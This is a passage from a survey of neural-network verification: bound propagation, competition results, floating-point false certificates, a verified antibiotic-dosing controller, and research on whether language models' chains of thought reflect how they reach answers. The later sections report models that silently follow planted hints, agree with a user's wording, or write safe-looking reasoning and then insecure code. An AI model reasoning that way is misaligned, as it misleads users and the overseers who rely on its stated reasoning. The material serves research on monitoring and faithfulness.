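| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |

The lower bound in the first row, −0.5, is too low to prove that *y* ≥ −0.1. The output could equal −0.5 only if the first ReLU output 0, which requires *x* = 0, and the second output 0.5, which requires *x* = 1. Interval bounds include this impossible combination because they don't record that both ReLUs receive the same *x*. The method is sound, since the true output always lies within the bounds, but it isn't complete. Splitting *X* at 0.5 solves the problem in this case because the lower bound is then 0 on both halves, which proves that *y* ≥ −0.1 everywhere.

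The loss of precision comes mainly from ReLUs whose input could be either negative or positive, which Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) call unstable neurons in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*. The second ReLU is unstable on the whole of *X* but stable on each half.

A more precise form of bound propagation tracks how each value depends on *x*. Between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, the graph of ReLU(*x* − 0.5) never rises above the line 0.5*x*, which joins its two ends. Therefore *y* ≥ *x* − 0.5*x* = 0.5*x* ≥ 0, which proves the property without splitting. An upper bound on *y* needs a line below the graph, and many lines qualify. The flat line 0 gives *y* ≤ *x* ≤ 1, while the line *x* − 0.5 gives *y* ≤ 0.5, the exact maximum. Some verifiers adjust the slopes of these lines automatically to tighten the bounds.

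The leading tools combine bounds with splitting in a procedure called branch and bound. Ren and colleagues describe the basic version:

1. Compute bounds for the whole problem. If they prove the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, choose a ReLU and split the problem in two, assuming in one half that the ReLU's input is negative and in the other that it isn't.
3. Compute bounds for each half, and keep splitting any part that the bounds don't settle.
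4. The property holds if the bounds prove every part. If some part still fails after every ReLU in it has been fixed, the property is false.

The order of the splits greatly affects speed. Ren and colleagues cut the average time by 17% to 30% by splitting on several ReLUs at once and skipping intermediate stages where the bounds were unlikely to be tight enough.

### From ACAS Xu to VNN-COMP 2026

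In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex, one of the first tools that could prove properties of deep ReLU networks and find counterexamples. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs, five inputs describing the positions and movements of the aircraft, and five outputs, one for each piece of advice. Verification took from seconds to days, depending on the property, and some runs never finished.

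ACAS Xu is now an easy test, though it is still part of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu combinations of network and property within the limit of about two minutes each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. A counterexample is often more useful to an engineer than a proof, because it gives an exact situation in which the network violates the property.

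The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses branch and bound with adjustable slopes. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition. The table shows its results on five of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Weights | Problems | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers for chatbots | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
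| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems for VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, though some of these allow changes to only a few pixels. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but more than a third of their problems remained unsettled. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks also exclude problems that simpler methods could prove, so the shares in the table aren't success rates for ordinary images.

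Vibecheck came second. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, a programming agent. It settled 3,108 problems, and the organisers penalised none of its answers.

The language models discussed later in this section have up to 70 billion weights, about 500 times as many as VGG-16.

### What a robustness certificate leaves out

A network is locally robust at an image if it gives that image and all similar images the same label, whether or not the label is correct. If a network labels a photograph of a dog "cat", a verifier may be able to prove that it labels every similar photograph "cat" too. A network that outputs "cat" for every input is robust at every image, because its label never changes.

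Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. Ladner and colleagues give figures for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 2 in each color value, on a scale from 0 to 255, labeled 83.5% of the test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. For a network of the same type trained with a larger *X*, allowing changes of up to 8, both figures were much lower, at 57.2% and 35.5%.

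Certified accuracy measures how often the network was right on both a test image and its close neighbours. People have to label the test images, so the measure doesn't certify the network's label for a new photograph.

The guarantee does not cover inputs outside *X*. Turning a photograph by a few degrees usually changes many colour values by more than 8, although a person would hardly notice. Some benchmarks cover camera movements, but only tiny ones, around a hundredth of a millimetre in one benchmark.

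Choosing *X* is even harder for text, because there is no obvious way to list every sentence with a given meaning. The sentence classifiers in the table decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. To build this benchmark, researchers took a sentence, generated variations of it, converted each one into a list of 30 numbers, and defined *X* as the smallest box containing all the lists. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The box also contains lists of numbers that don't correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be inputs that no user could type.

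### Limits of computation

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a property of a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are equally hard in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all. Another is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, with conditions such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*".

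One VNN-COMP benchmark encodes 3-SAT problems as networks, which shows why verification is at least as hard as 3-SAT. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) is 1 when the condition "*a* or *b* or not *c*" is false, and 0 when it is true. A network can add up one such term for each condition. To rule out values between 0 and 1, it can also add up *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) over all the variables, since this term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. An input that makes both totals zero is a solution to the 3-SAT problem. A verifier that could quickly find such an input, or prove that none exists, would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

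Until recently, many computer scientists also accepted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implied that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables and, through encodings like this one, that verifying networks takes exponential time in the number of inputs. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a proof that Lean checked, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis no longer have any support. The refutation doesn't make verification easy, because translating a network into 3-SAT can add so many variables that the new algorithm loses its advantage. The NP-completeness result still stands, and whether 3-SAT or any other NP-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time (the P versus NP question) remains open.

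These results concern the hardest cases. Branch and bound settles many practical problems in seconds because most ReLUs are stable or don't affect the property.

The theoretical limits are more severe for transformers. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether any text makes a given encoder accept, where an encoder is a transformer that reads a whole text and either accepts or rejects it. A verifier must determine this kind of thing to prove that no input violates a property. The problem is undecidable for encoders as theorists usually define them, meaning that no program can solve it correctly in every case.

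Real computers store numbers with a fixed number of digits, and Sälzer and colleagues found that this restriction can make the problem decidable, though it remains very hard. Some versions are at least as hard as every problem in the class NEXPTIME, whose hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time method. The proof doesn't assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis or that P differs from NP.

Limiting the length of the text also makes the problem decidable, because only finitely many texts remain. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens, which is far too many to check them all.

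### Rounding errors

The hand proof above treats *x* and *y* as exact real numbers, and most verifiers do the same. Computers usually work in floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds the result of each operation. In the common 32-bit format, numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.03 to 1,000,000 gives 1,000,000. Subtracting 1,000,000 then gives 0 instead of 0.03.

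In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) showed that rounding when the network runs can make a robustness certificate false, even if the certifying program is formally verified and calculates with exact fractions. The program finds a number *L* that limits how fast one label's lead over another can shrink as the input changes. It certifies an image if the lead is greater than *L* × *ε*, where *ε* is the largest input change the certificate covers. For example, if the lead is 5, *L* = 10 and *ε* = 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 3, so the label can't change. The program deliberately overestimates *L*, but the margin this leaves does not always absorb the rounding errors.

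The margin didn't always prevent false certificates. For three image classifiers, Murray found pairs of inputs that the program had certified would get the same label but that the network labeled differently. For normally trained networks this matters little in practice, since the inputs were at most about two millionths apart. A search of the test images found no false certificates at the distances people normally use.

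The result changed when Murray altered the weights. He added a million to every output of the last hidden layer of a network that reads handwritten digits, and adjusted the final layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the changes almost cancel. In floating point, they cause rounding errors that hide small differences, as in the example with 0.03. The network still labeled 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes to a network that classifies small photographs produced at least 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total. Someone who wants a certificate for an unsafe network could exploit these rounding errors, so the risk depends partly on who supplies the weights.

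Murray solves this by requiring a lead greater than *L* × *ε* plus an upper limit on the rounding errors anywhere in *X*. The new method rejected every certificate that he had shown to be false, and on most of the networks it rejected few others. He proved the underlying theory in Rocq, but the program that applies it is unverified Python.

Rounding also complicates judging at VNN-COMP. In earlier years the organisers allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that broke the rules slightly, so one tool could prove a property while another submitted an accepted counterexample to it. Since 2026 a counterexample must lie exactly within *X*, and the organisers run the network on it with one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on borderline cases can still depend on that choice of software.

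### Proofs that nobody can recheck

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. When a verifier reports that a property holds, there is usually nothing to check, so the user has to trust the verifier. A Lean proof requires less trust because other people can check it with another kernel.

A verifier could in principle produce a certificate. For the small network above, the certificate would consist of the instruction to split at 0.5 and the last two rows of the table, and a simple program could check the arithmetic. For a large network, it might contain thousands of parts, each with its own bounds. Some researchers have built tools that produce such certificates, but VNN-COMP doesn't require them yet. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a longer-term goal.

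In the meantime, the competition relies on penalties. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it. The organisers can therefore detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proving all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT received full marks because nobody found a counterexample, but the benchmark's creators had left out almost every case where a search could find one. On other benchmarks, the organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers. ACT may be right about all 200 properties, but the competition results can't confirm it.

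Two benchmarks test for false proofs directly. One uses the disguised 3-SAT problems, whose answers the organisers know in advance. The other contains counterexamples that its creators planted where common search methods are unlikely to find them. Even α,β-CROWN received one penalty on the planted counterexamples. Bugs can also affect how a tool reports its results. Agate, a new tool, received 955 penalties, partly because a last-minute error corrupted the counterexamples it submitted.

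### A proof about a whole dosing system

A network is often one component of a larger system, and people want to know whether the system is safe. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, divide such a proof into three lemmas:

1. The system is safe with any controller that meets a certain requirement.
2. A network meets the requirement if it has a certain network property.
3. The trained network has that property.

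People can prove the first lemma in a proof assistant, which can handle physics and unlimited time. But proof assistants work poorly on neural networks, and the largest network verified entirely in one had a few hundred neurons. Specialised solvers can handle networks with up to millions of neurons and are the natural choice for the third lemma.

The second lemma is needed because the two tools describe the same situation in different terms. In an example from Daggitt and colleagues, a network steers a car in a crosswind. The requirement applies when the car's sensor reading puts it within 3.25 metres of the centre of the road, but the network receives rescaled inputs, in which 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625. If an engineer got this conversion wrong, the proof assistant and the solver could both accept their proofs, but the proofs would be about different situations. Their language, Vehicle,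 generates the input for both tools from a single specification.

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) applies Vehicle to a network that sets doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Too much of the drug can damage the kidneys, and too little may not cure the infection. Every 12 hours the network receives the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and it outputs a dose. The goal is to prove that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however long the treatment lasts.

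A solver can't reason about an unlimited series of doses. Sirman and colleagues therefore looked for a property of a single dose that would be enough:

*c* + *K* × *d* ≤ *C*

Here *c* is the current concentration, *d* is the dose the network outputs, *K* is the most that one unit of the drug can raise the concentration, and *C* is the safe limit. Suppose *C* is 20 and 100 milligrams raise the concentration by at most 1. If the current concentration is 14, the dose can be at most 600 milligrams. The solver Marabou checked a slightly stricter version of this property for every concentration from 0 to *C* and every combination of the other inputs within set ranges.

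The Rocq proof then covers every dose by induction. When a new dose is due, the previous doses have already had their peak effect, so the concentration they cause can only fall. The new dose adds at most *K* × *d*, which the network property keeps within the limit. At the next dose the concentration is again no higher than *C*, so the same argument applies.

The network property is simple because Rocq does the difficult work, and the same approach could help with other systems. The guarantee has several limits, though:

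- Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, with no certificate to check. A bug in Marabou or in Vehicle could invalidate the whole proof.
- The property covers patients with a temperature between 36.5 °C and 40 °C, for example. If a patient's temperature falls to 36.4 °C, the proof no longer applies.
- The proof is about a simplified model of the body in which the patient takes the drug by mouth, whereas doctors usually give vancomycin for severe infections by drip. If the model or a patient's value of *K* is wrong, the real concentration could exceed the limit.
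- A controller that gave almost no drug would also satisfy the property. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients, since they built it only to demonstrate the method.

The theorem as stated also has a gap. Its total concentration includes only the effects of the doses that the network gives, so it leaves out any drug already in the patient's blood at the start, even though that drug influences the first dose. The gap looks easy to close, because the induction would still work if that drug were past its peak and declining. A proof assistant can't detect this kind of mismatch, because the theorem is valid as written.

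### Bounding the behaviour of a language model

A language model can give different responses to the same prompt, so a useful property might be that at least 90% of them are acceptable. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to compute guaranteed bounds on the percentage of acceptable responses to one prompt. The method needs a fixed test, such as a program that looks for insecure code, to accept or reject any complete response.

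BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses, in which each branch adds a token. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. At every stage, BEAVER takes the most probable branch that it hasn't settled. If the response is complete, BEAVER applies the test; otherwise, it runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token.

Suppose that a model starts its response with "Yes" with probability 0.7, with "No" with probability 0.2 and with something else with probability 0.1. Suppose also that the test accepts the complete response "Yes" and rejects the complete response "No". Before BEAVER checks any complete responses, the share of acceptable ones could be anything from 0 to 1. It checks "Yes" first. The response ends there 90% of the time, so the complete response "Yes" has a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the lower bound rises to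 0.63. BEAVER then checks "No", which ends there 80% of the time and so has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The upper bound falls to 0.84. The remaining 0.21 belongs to responses that BEAVER hasn't checked. Even if the test accepts all of them, only 84% of the responses are acceptable, so the model fails the 90% requirement for this prompt.

These bounds don't depend on chance, unlike an estimate from random samples. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that choosing the most probable branch first settles every response above a given probability in the fewest runs of the model. They tested five models with 4 billion to 70 billion weights. One test used 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic text. For Llama-3.3-70B, BEAVER proved that 279 of the prompts would produce toxic text more than 10% of the time, and that one would not. It left the other 20 undecided. A method that drew random responses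 and added up their probabilities settled only 34 prompts. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt.

The bounds apply to the test's results, and the test may be a poor measure of what people care about. The toxicity test was itself a neural network, and a response counted as toxic if its score was high enough. In these experiments, "safe" also allowed up to 10% of responses to fail.

Responses in the experiments were at most 32 tokens long. If a model gives its preferred token a probability of 0.9 at every step, its most probable response has a probability of about 3% at 32 tokens and about 10⁻²³ at 500. No single long response is probable enough to raise the lower bound noticeably, so proving that a prompt is safe quickly becomes impractical as responses get longer. Proving that a prompt is risky may still be possible, because one insecure line near the beginning may be enough to reject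 every response that contains it.

BEAVER's guarantee also covers only one prompt, whereas a network property covers every input in a set. BEAVER adds up the probabilities of the outputs for that prompt. Changing one word of the prompt changes those probabilities, so the computation has to start again.

To assess more than one prompt at a time, Wadhwa and colleagues ran BEAVER on random samples from a large collection of prompts they had generated. They concluded with 95% confidence that, for each of the five models, at least 42% of the prompts in a collection about private email addresses were risky. A few hundred prompts are enough to show that risky ones are common, but sampling provides much weaker evidence that a model is safe. Even if all 300 prompts in a sample were safe, up to about 1% of the collection could still be risky, and an attacker can search for those prompts or write one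 that isn't in the collection.

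## Whether the checked argument is the one the model used

Proof assistants and solvers can establish that a written argument is valid. Concluding that the model that wrote it reasons validly requires also assuming that the computation behind the answer followed the written steps. A checker can't confirm this because it processes only the text. Predicting how the model will handle other questions requires the further assumption that it will work the same way on them.

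### Three systems with the same proof

Suppose a user tells three AI systems, "I think the sum of two odd numbers is always even," and asks whether this is right. All three say yes and print the same proof. Two odd numbers have the form 2*j* + 1 and 2*k* + 1, so their sum is 2(*j* + *k* + 1), which is even. The systems arrived at it differently:

- The deriving system worked the proof out from the definition of an odd number.
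- The recalling system copied it from a textbook in its training data.
- The agreeing system settled on "yes" because the user's wording favoured it, then looked for a proof and found one.

Lean would accept all three proofs, and the theorem would be equally certain whichever system produced it. The user then says, "I think the sum of three odd numbers is always even," which is false, since 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The deriving system can use its method again and find that the sum is 2(*j* + *k* + *l* + 1) + 1, which is odd. The recalling system will answer correctly if its training data covered the question, and otherwise may repeat the proof it knows. The agreeing system will agree again. A sound checker would reject any proof it offered of this claim, but without a checker the user gets a wrong answer and possibly a persuasive argument for it.

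Real systems probably mix these methods, and their accepted proofs can be a poor guide to how they will do on the next problem. *TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes 150 exercises from Terence Tao's Lean version of his analysis textbook, which builds many concepts from scratch, and pairs each with an equivalent statement that uses the standard definitions in Mathlib. With 128 attempts per problem, the strongest specialised prover tested proved 72.7% of the Mathlib versions and 49.3% of Tao's. Across the specialised provers, the success rate fell by about 26 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1, with eight attempts, fell from 64.7% to 52.0%.

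Lean checked every successful proof, so proofs in either version were equally good certificates. The drop doesn't show that the provers were recalling proofs, because Tao's versions also use unfamiliar definitions, and results from Mathlib may not apply to them directly.

### Changing a step to see whether the answer changes

A chain of thought is faithful if its stated steps produced the answer. This is a claim about cause and effect, so the natural test is to change a step. If the answer depends on that step, it should change accordingly.

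Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, made this precise with small transformers that they trained on chains such as

7 × 8 − 6 → 56 − 6 → 50

(In their arithmetic, numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, which makes no difference here.) Let *A*(*p*, *s*) be the model's answer after a problem *p* and a written step *s*. They define two extremes:

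- Stepwise reasoning: *A*(*p*, *s*) is the value of *s*, for every *p* and *s*.
- Skip-step reasoning: *A*(*p*, *s*) is the value of *p*, for every *p* and *s*.

A model that computes its answer from its written steps and one that reaches its answer without them can write exactly the same chain of reasoning. If someone changes 56 − 6 to 60 − 6 in that chain, the first model answers 54, while the second still answers 50.

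Validity and faithfulness are therefore independent. The table gives an example of each combination for the problem 7 × 8 − 6.

| Model's written step | Model's answer | Answer if the step becomes 60 − 6 | Valid | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 − 6 | 50 | 54 | Yes | Yes |
| 56 − 6 | 50 | 50 | Yes | No |
| 54 − 6 | 48 | 54 | No | Yes |
| 54 − 6 | 50 | 50 | No | No |

Wang and colleagues call a model perfectly faithful only if it also writes the correct step. The table omits this requirement because a wrong step can still be the one the model used to produce its answer.

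Models trained on error-free chains learned stepwise reasoning, although skip-step reasoning would also have fit the data perfectly. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a bias in training towards simpler rules, because the written step needs one operation and the original problem needs two. When too many of the written steps in the training data contained errors, the models learned skip-step reasoning instead. In one run, with errors in 10% of the written steps and 1% of the problems, the model first learned to reason stepwise. With more training it became less faithful, first becoming uncertain whenever the problem and the step disagreed, and eventually ignoring the step. These were tiny networks with a single written step, so the thresholds may not carry over to large models.

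### Tests on language models

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) changed reasoning steps inside the network while leaving the visible text unchanged. Their puzzles used invented names. For example, given that Dax's friend is Wug and Wug's teacher is Fep, the model has to name the teacher of Dax's friend, and it writes "Wug" as an intermediate step. They also ran the model on a version of the puzzle in which that step had a different result, then copied the network's internal values at that step from the altered run into the original one.

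With the model Qwen3-4B, the answer switched to the one the copied step implied in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the values were copied to a random position. When the researchers edited the written word, the answer switched in 88.2% of cases, and they conclude that text edits overstate how much a stated step drives the answer. Part of this gap may come from the copying method, because copying a changed fact into the prompt, which should always change the answer, worked only 83% of the time. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its stated steps as the puzzles got longer, with the rate falling from 68.4% for two steps to 29.7% for six.

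Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions by the model Gemma-2-9B, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The final answer was wrong 3.9% of the time on school word problems, 22.3% on multiple-choice knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Numerical errors led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time on difficult arithmetic, so the kind of error doesn't explain the difference. Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning is mostly decorative on tasks a model finds easy and affects the answer more on tasks it finds hard.

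"Decorative" may be too strong a word, because a model that relied on 56 in its original solution can still correct the step when it is changed to 7 × 8 = 60. The answer then stays the same even though the original step helped produce it. Jia and Mu say they measure how tightly the text constrains what follows, not whether it reflects the internal computation. They also found that changing the judging model's instructions greatly shifted the split between errors counted as silently ignored and errors counted as openly corrected, but didn't change the share of wrong answers.

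### Safe reasoning followed by a risky answer

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought and then a separate final answer. An overseer who reads only the chain has to assume that the answer will match it. Wadhwa and colleagues tested this assumption with BEAVER, their method for computing guaranteed bounds on the share of acceptable responses. They used ten prompts per task, drew 50 chains for each prompt from two models, and bounded the probability of an unacceptable answer after each chain. They counted an answer as risky if this probability was certain to be above 10%.

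| Task | Model | Chains that looked safe | Followed by a risky answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing code | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 49 | 11 (22%) |
| Completing code | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 164 | 80 (49%) |
| Prompts that invite toxic text | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 103 | 6 (5.8%) |
| Prompts that invite toxic text | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 301 | 9 (3.0%) |

In the coding task, a chain looked safe if its last code draft passed a detector of insecure code. In the toxicity task, it looked safe if it ended with a decision to refuse.

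In the coding cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft in the chain stopped just before the line that the benchmark marks as insecure, and the final answer added that line. The detector passed the draft because it was unfinished. Someone reading the chain would still have missed the risk, but the mismatch doesn't necessarily show that the model planned one solution and wrote another.

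The low toxicity figures don't mean that the other answers were safe. After the 301 refusing chains from the Qwen3 model, BEAVER proved only one answer safe and left 291 undecided. A refusal can be worded in many ways, each improbable, so the bounds stay wide.

The experiment also shows that chains influence answers. For nine of the ten coding prompts, R1-Distill gave risky answers after some chains and safe answers after others. Each prompt stayed the same, so the difference came from the chain.

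### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Another kind of test is to add an influence to the prompt and check whether it appears in the chain. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asked 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint towards a wrong answer. The hints included statements that a Stanford professor had given the answer, that the model had picked it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer that a written hint suggested, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain acknowledged relying on the hint.

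The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They acknowledged the answer-key hint 79.4% of the time, the professor hint 53.9% and the earlier-conversation hint 35.5%.

These rates depend heavily on the scoring. Young also used a keyword search, with a panel of three models to judge the chains it didn't match. This raised the overall rate to 82.6% and the rate for the professor hint to 97.3%. The keyword search counted any chain that mentioned the professor's view, whereas Claude judged whether the chain depended on it. The wording of the hints probably matters too. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's study, but only 39% in an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, whose hints were less explicit.

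A user who sees only the final answer learns even less. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did.

If a hint changed the answer and the chain doesn't mention it, the chain has left out a cause, but its steps may still have affected the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, took chains that a hint test had labeled unfaithful and replaced each one with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many of their settings, and 60% in one. They also found that a hint can act partly through a chain that never mentions it. The hint might, for instance, steer the chain towards facts that favour the suggested answer.

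Zaman and Srivastava argue that some chains leave out a hint just because no short text can list everything that influenced a network. When they drew 16 chains per question from one small model, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90%. This is weak reassurance for someone who reads a single chain, because even if each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 chains would include at least one mention 89% of the time. Drawing more chains made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or formatting.

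*Thought Branches* (2025) distinguishes two ways an unmentioned hint might work. It might cause a highly illogical step that the same model would recognise as flawed without the hint, or it might add a slight bias that builds up over many steps. Resampling the chain from different points can show where the hint takes effect. A logic checker might catch the illogical step, but it would accept a chain in which every step was valid and the hint had affected only which facts the model brought up.

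Hint tests are good at showing that a chain of thought omits a cause, because the researchers put that cause in the prompt. They can't show how often models respond to influences that nobody planted. A chain that mentions the hint may still misdescribe how the model got from the hint to its answer.

### Spotting an unfaithful chain from its text

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, give an example of an unfaithful chain of thought that would probably pass a validity check. Llama-3.1-8B answered E to a mathematics question whose correct answer was B. When given a hint that the answer was B, it wrote a derivation of B that looked flawless at every step and never mentioned the hint.

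They collected 255 such chains on mathematics problems from two models. But when they asked the questions again without the hint, the models solved 59% of them in a single new attempt. In many of these cases, the model may have got the right answer by chance on the second try, whether or not the hint helped.

Angdembay and colleagues also tested whether automatic measures could pick out unfaithful chains, using FaithCoT-Bench, more than 1,000 chains from four models that two experts had labeled for Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025). Predicting unfaithfulness only from whether the answer was wrong scored 0.70, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge without access to the correct answers, scored 0.78 overall, with 0.83 on chains with right answers and 0.68 on chains with wrong ones. On chains with wrong answers, none of the simpler measures did detectably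 better than guessing.

Measures of an argument's logical structure, such as how far back in the argument each step's premises appear, scored at most 0.54. These measures are much cruder than VeriCoT's solver, but the result shows that an argument's structure is weak evidence of its origin.

A common test removes one step at a time and treats a chain as faithful if this changes the model's confidence in the answer. It scored 0.35, worse than guessing. Removing steps had the least effect on chains that had right answers and that the experts had labeled faithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can fill in a missing step, which is harder to do when the justification was built around a given answer.

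The experts' labels are also imperfect, because nobody could observe the models' internal reasoning and the experts had to look for signs of unfaithfulness in the text. Shen and colleagues attribute about 42% of the unfaithful chains to justification after the fact and 58% to breaks in the reasoning, such as skipped steps. A break of this kind is a flaw in the argument whatever its origin, so the labels partly measure validity. This may be one reason why chains labelled unfaithful often have wrong answers. In the data that Angdembay and colleagues analysed, 233 of 340 unfaithful chains had wrong answers. Another 281 chains had wrong answers, but the experts judged their reasoning faithful.

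### Does the process matter if every output is checked?

A strong reply to all of this is that if a sound checker tests every output, nobody needs to know how the model produced it. Harmonic's Tudor Achim relied on this reasoning when he said that formal verification had already dealt with trustworthiness.

For theorems with an agreed statement, the reply is correct. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean made many mistakes, but nobody had to trace each part of the proof to the written thoughts that led to it, because the proof was itself the product rather than an account of how the agents had reached some other answer. Even the agreeing system from the thought experiment is harmless here.

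The reply fails for outputs that nobody checks, such as a model's explanations and advice. The model's record of accepted proofs supports trust in those outputs only if the model works in a similar way without a checker. The agreeing system could have a perfect record with a checker and still mislead its users as soon as they stopped using one.

The check may also not cover the model's choice of what to prove. Suppose a company asks a model whether its payment software is ready and mentions that the launch is tomorrow. The model proves that the software always rounds totals correctly and never processes a transfer twice, and it recommends launching. Both proofs are valid, but the deadline may have led the model to choose properties that were easy to prove and skip the question of who can authorise a transfer. The proofs would not reveal this. Engineers can reduce the problem by deciding in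 advance which properties the model must prove.

A checker can also miss omissions, because it tests only what it is given. In Wadhwa and colleagues' coding task, the solution is to run the detector on the final answer, which contains the insecure line. That doesn't help when the final answer also omits something important. A summary of the evidence for a drug, for example, could contain only true sentences and still leave out the trials that failed. To catch this, a checker would need a specification of what the summary has to include.

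New situations matter less when a checker is available, because a model with a bad method then leaves more questions unanswered instead of answering them wrongly. Without a checker, people have to predict the model's behaviour from its past results. Testing on many representative problems can support these predictions even if nobody knows how the model works, but the evidence is weaker when conditions change. Stepwise and skip-step models can agree on every ordinary problem and differ only when something alters the written step. Jia and Mu point out that such alterations can happen in practice, for example when a tool or a retrieved document inserts a wrong figure into the chain. A stepwise model would carry the wrong figure into its answer, while a skip-step model would ignore it, so the unfaithful model is safer in that situation.

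## Turning a learned algorithm into a program that can be proved correct

A proof about the algorithm inside a network could show how the network will behave in a new situation, which tests may not reveal. The most literal version of the crystallization idea is to find that algorithm in the weights, write it as a program and prove the program correct.

### Tegmark's proposal

Tegmark proposes running verified code in place of a trained network. People would write a specification, and AI tools would export what the network had learned as code, with a proof that the code meets the specification. As with Lean, people would need to trust only a small proof checker, which he puts at about 300 lines of Python. He compares this to what people would do if the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio found a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station. They would ask him to code the algorithm and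 would then verify the code, rather than put him on board to steer.

The plan depends on what share of a network's knowledge can be turned into code. Tegmark conjectures that this share grows with intelligence. Cats can't write programs, people can write down a modest part of what they know, and he expects systems close to superintelligence to be able to turn far more of their knowledge into code. He doesn't say how to measure the share.

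In an earlier talk, Tegmark suggested that most of the weights in a large language model store facts, and that only a small part implements algorithms. If so, people could move the facts into a database and prove theorems about the algorithms. The proofs wouldn't cover the facts, though, so a verified route planner could still give wrong directions if its map were wrong.

### From a trained network to Python

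Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tested the idea on small networks. Tegmark is one of the authors. Their method, MIPS, uses recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a running memory called the hidden state:

*h*ᵢ = *f*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *x*ᵢ)

*y*ᵢ = *g*(*h*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the current item, *h*ᵢ is the new hidden state and *y*ᵢ is the output. MIPS has four steps:

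1. It trains networks of different sizes and looks for the smallest one that gets a whole batch of test examples right.
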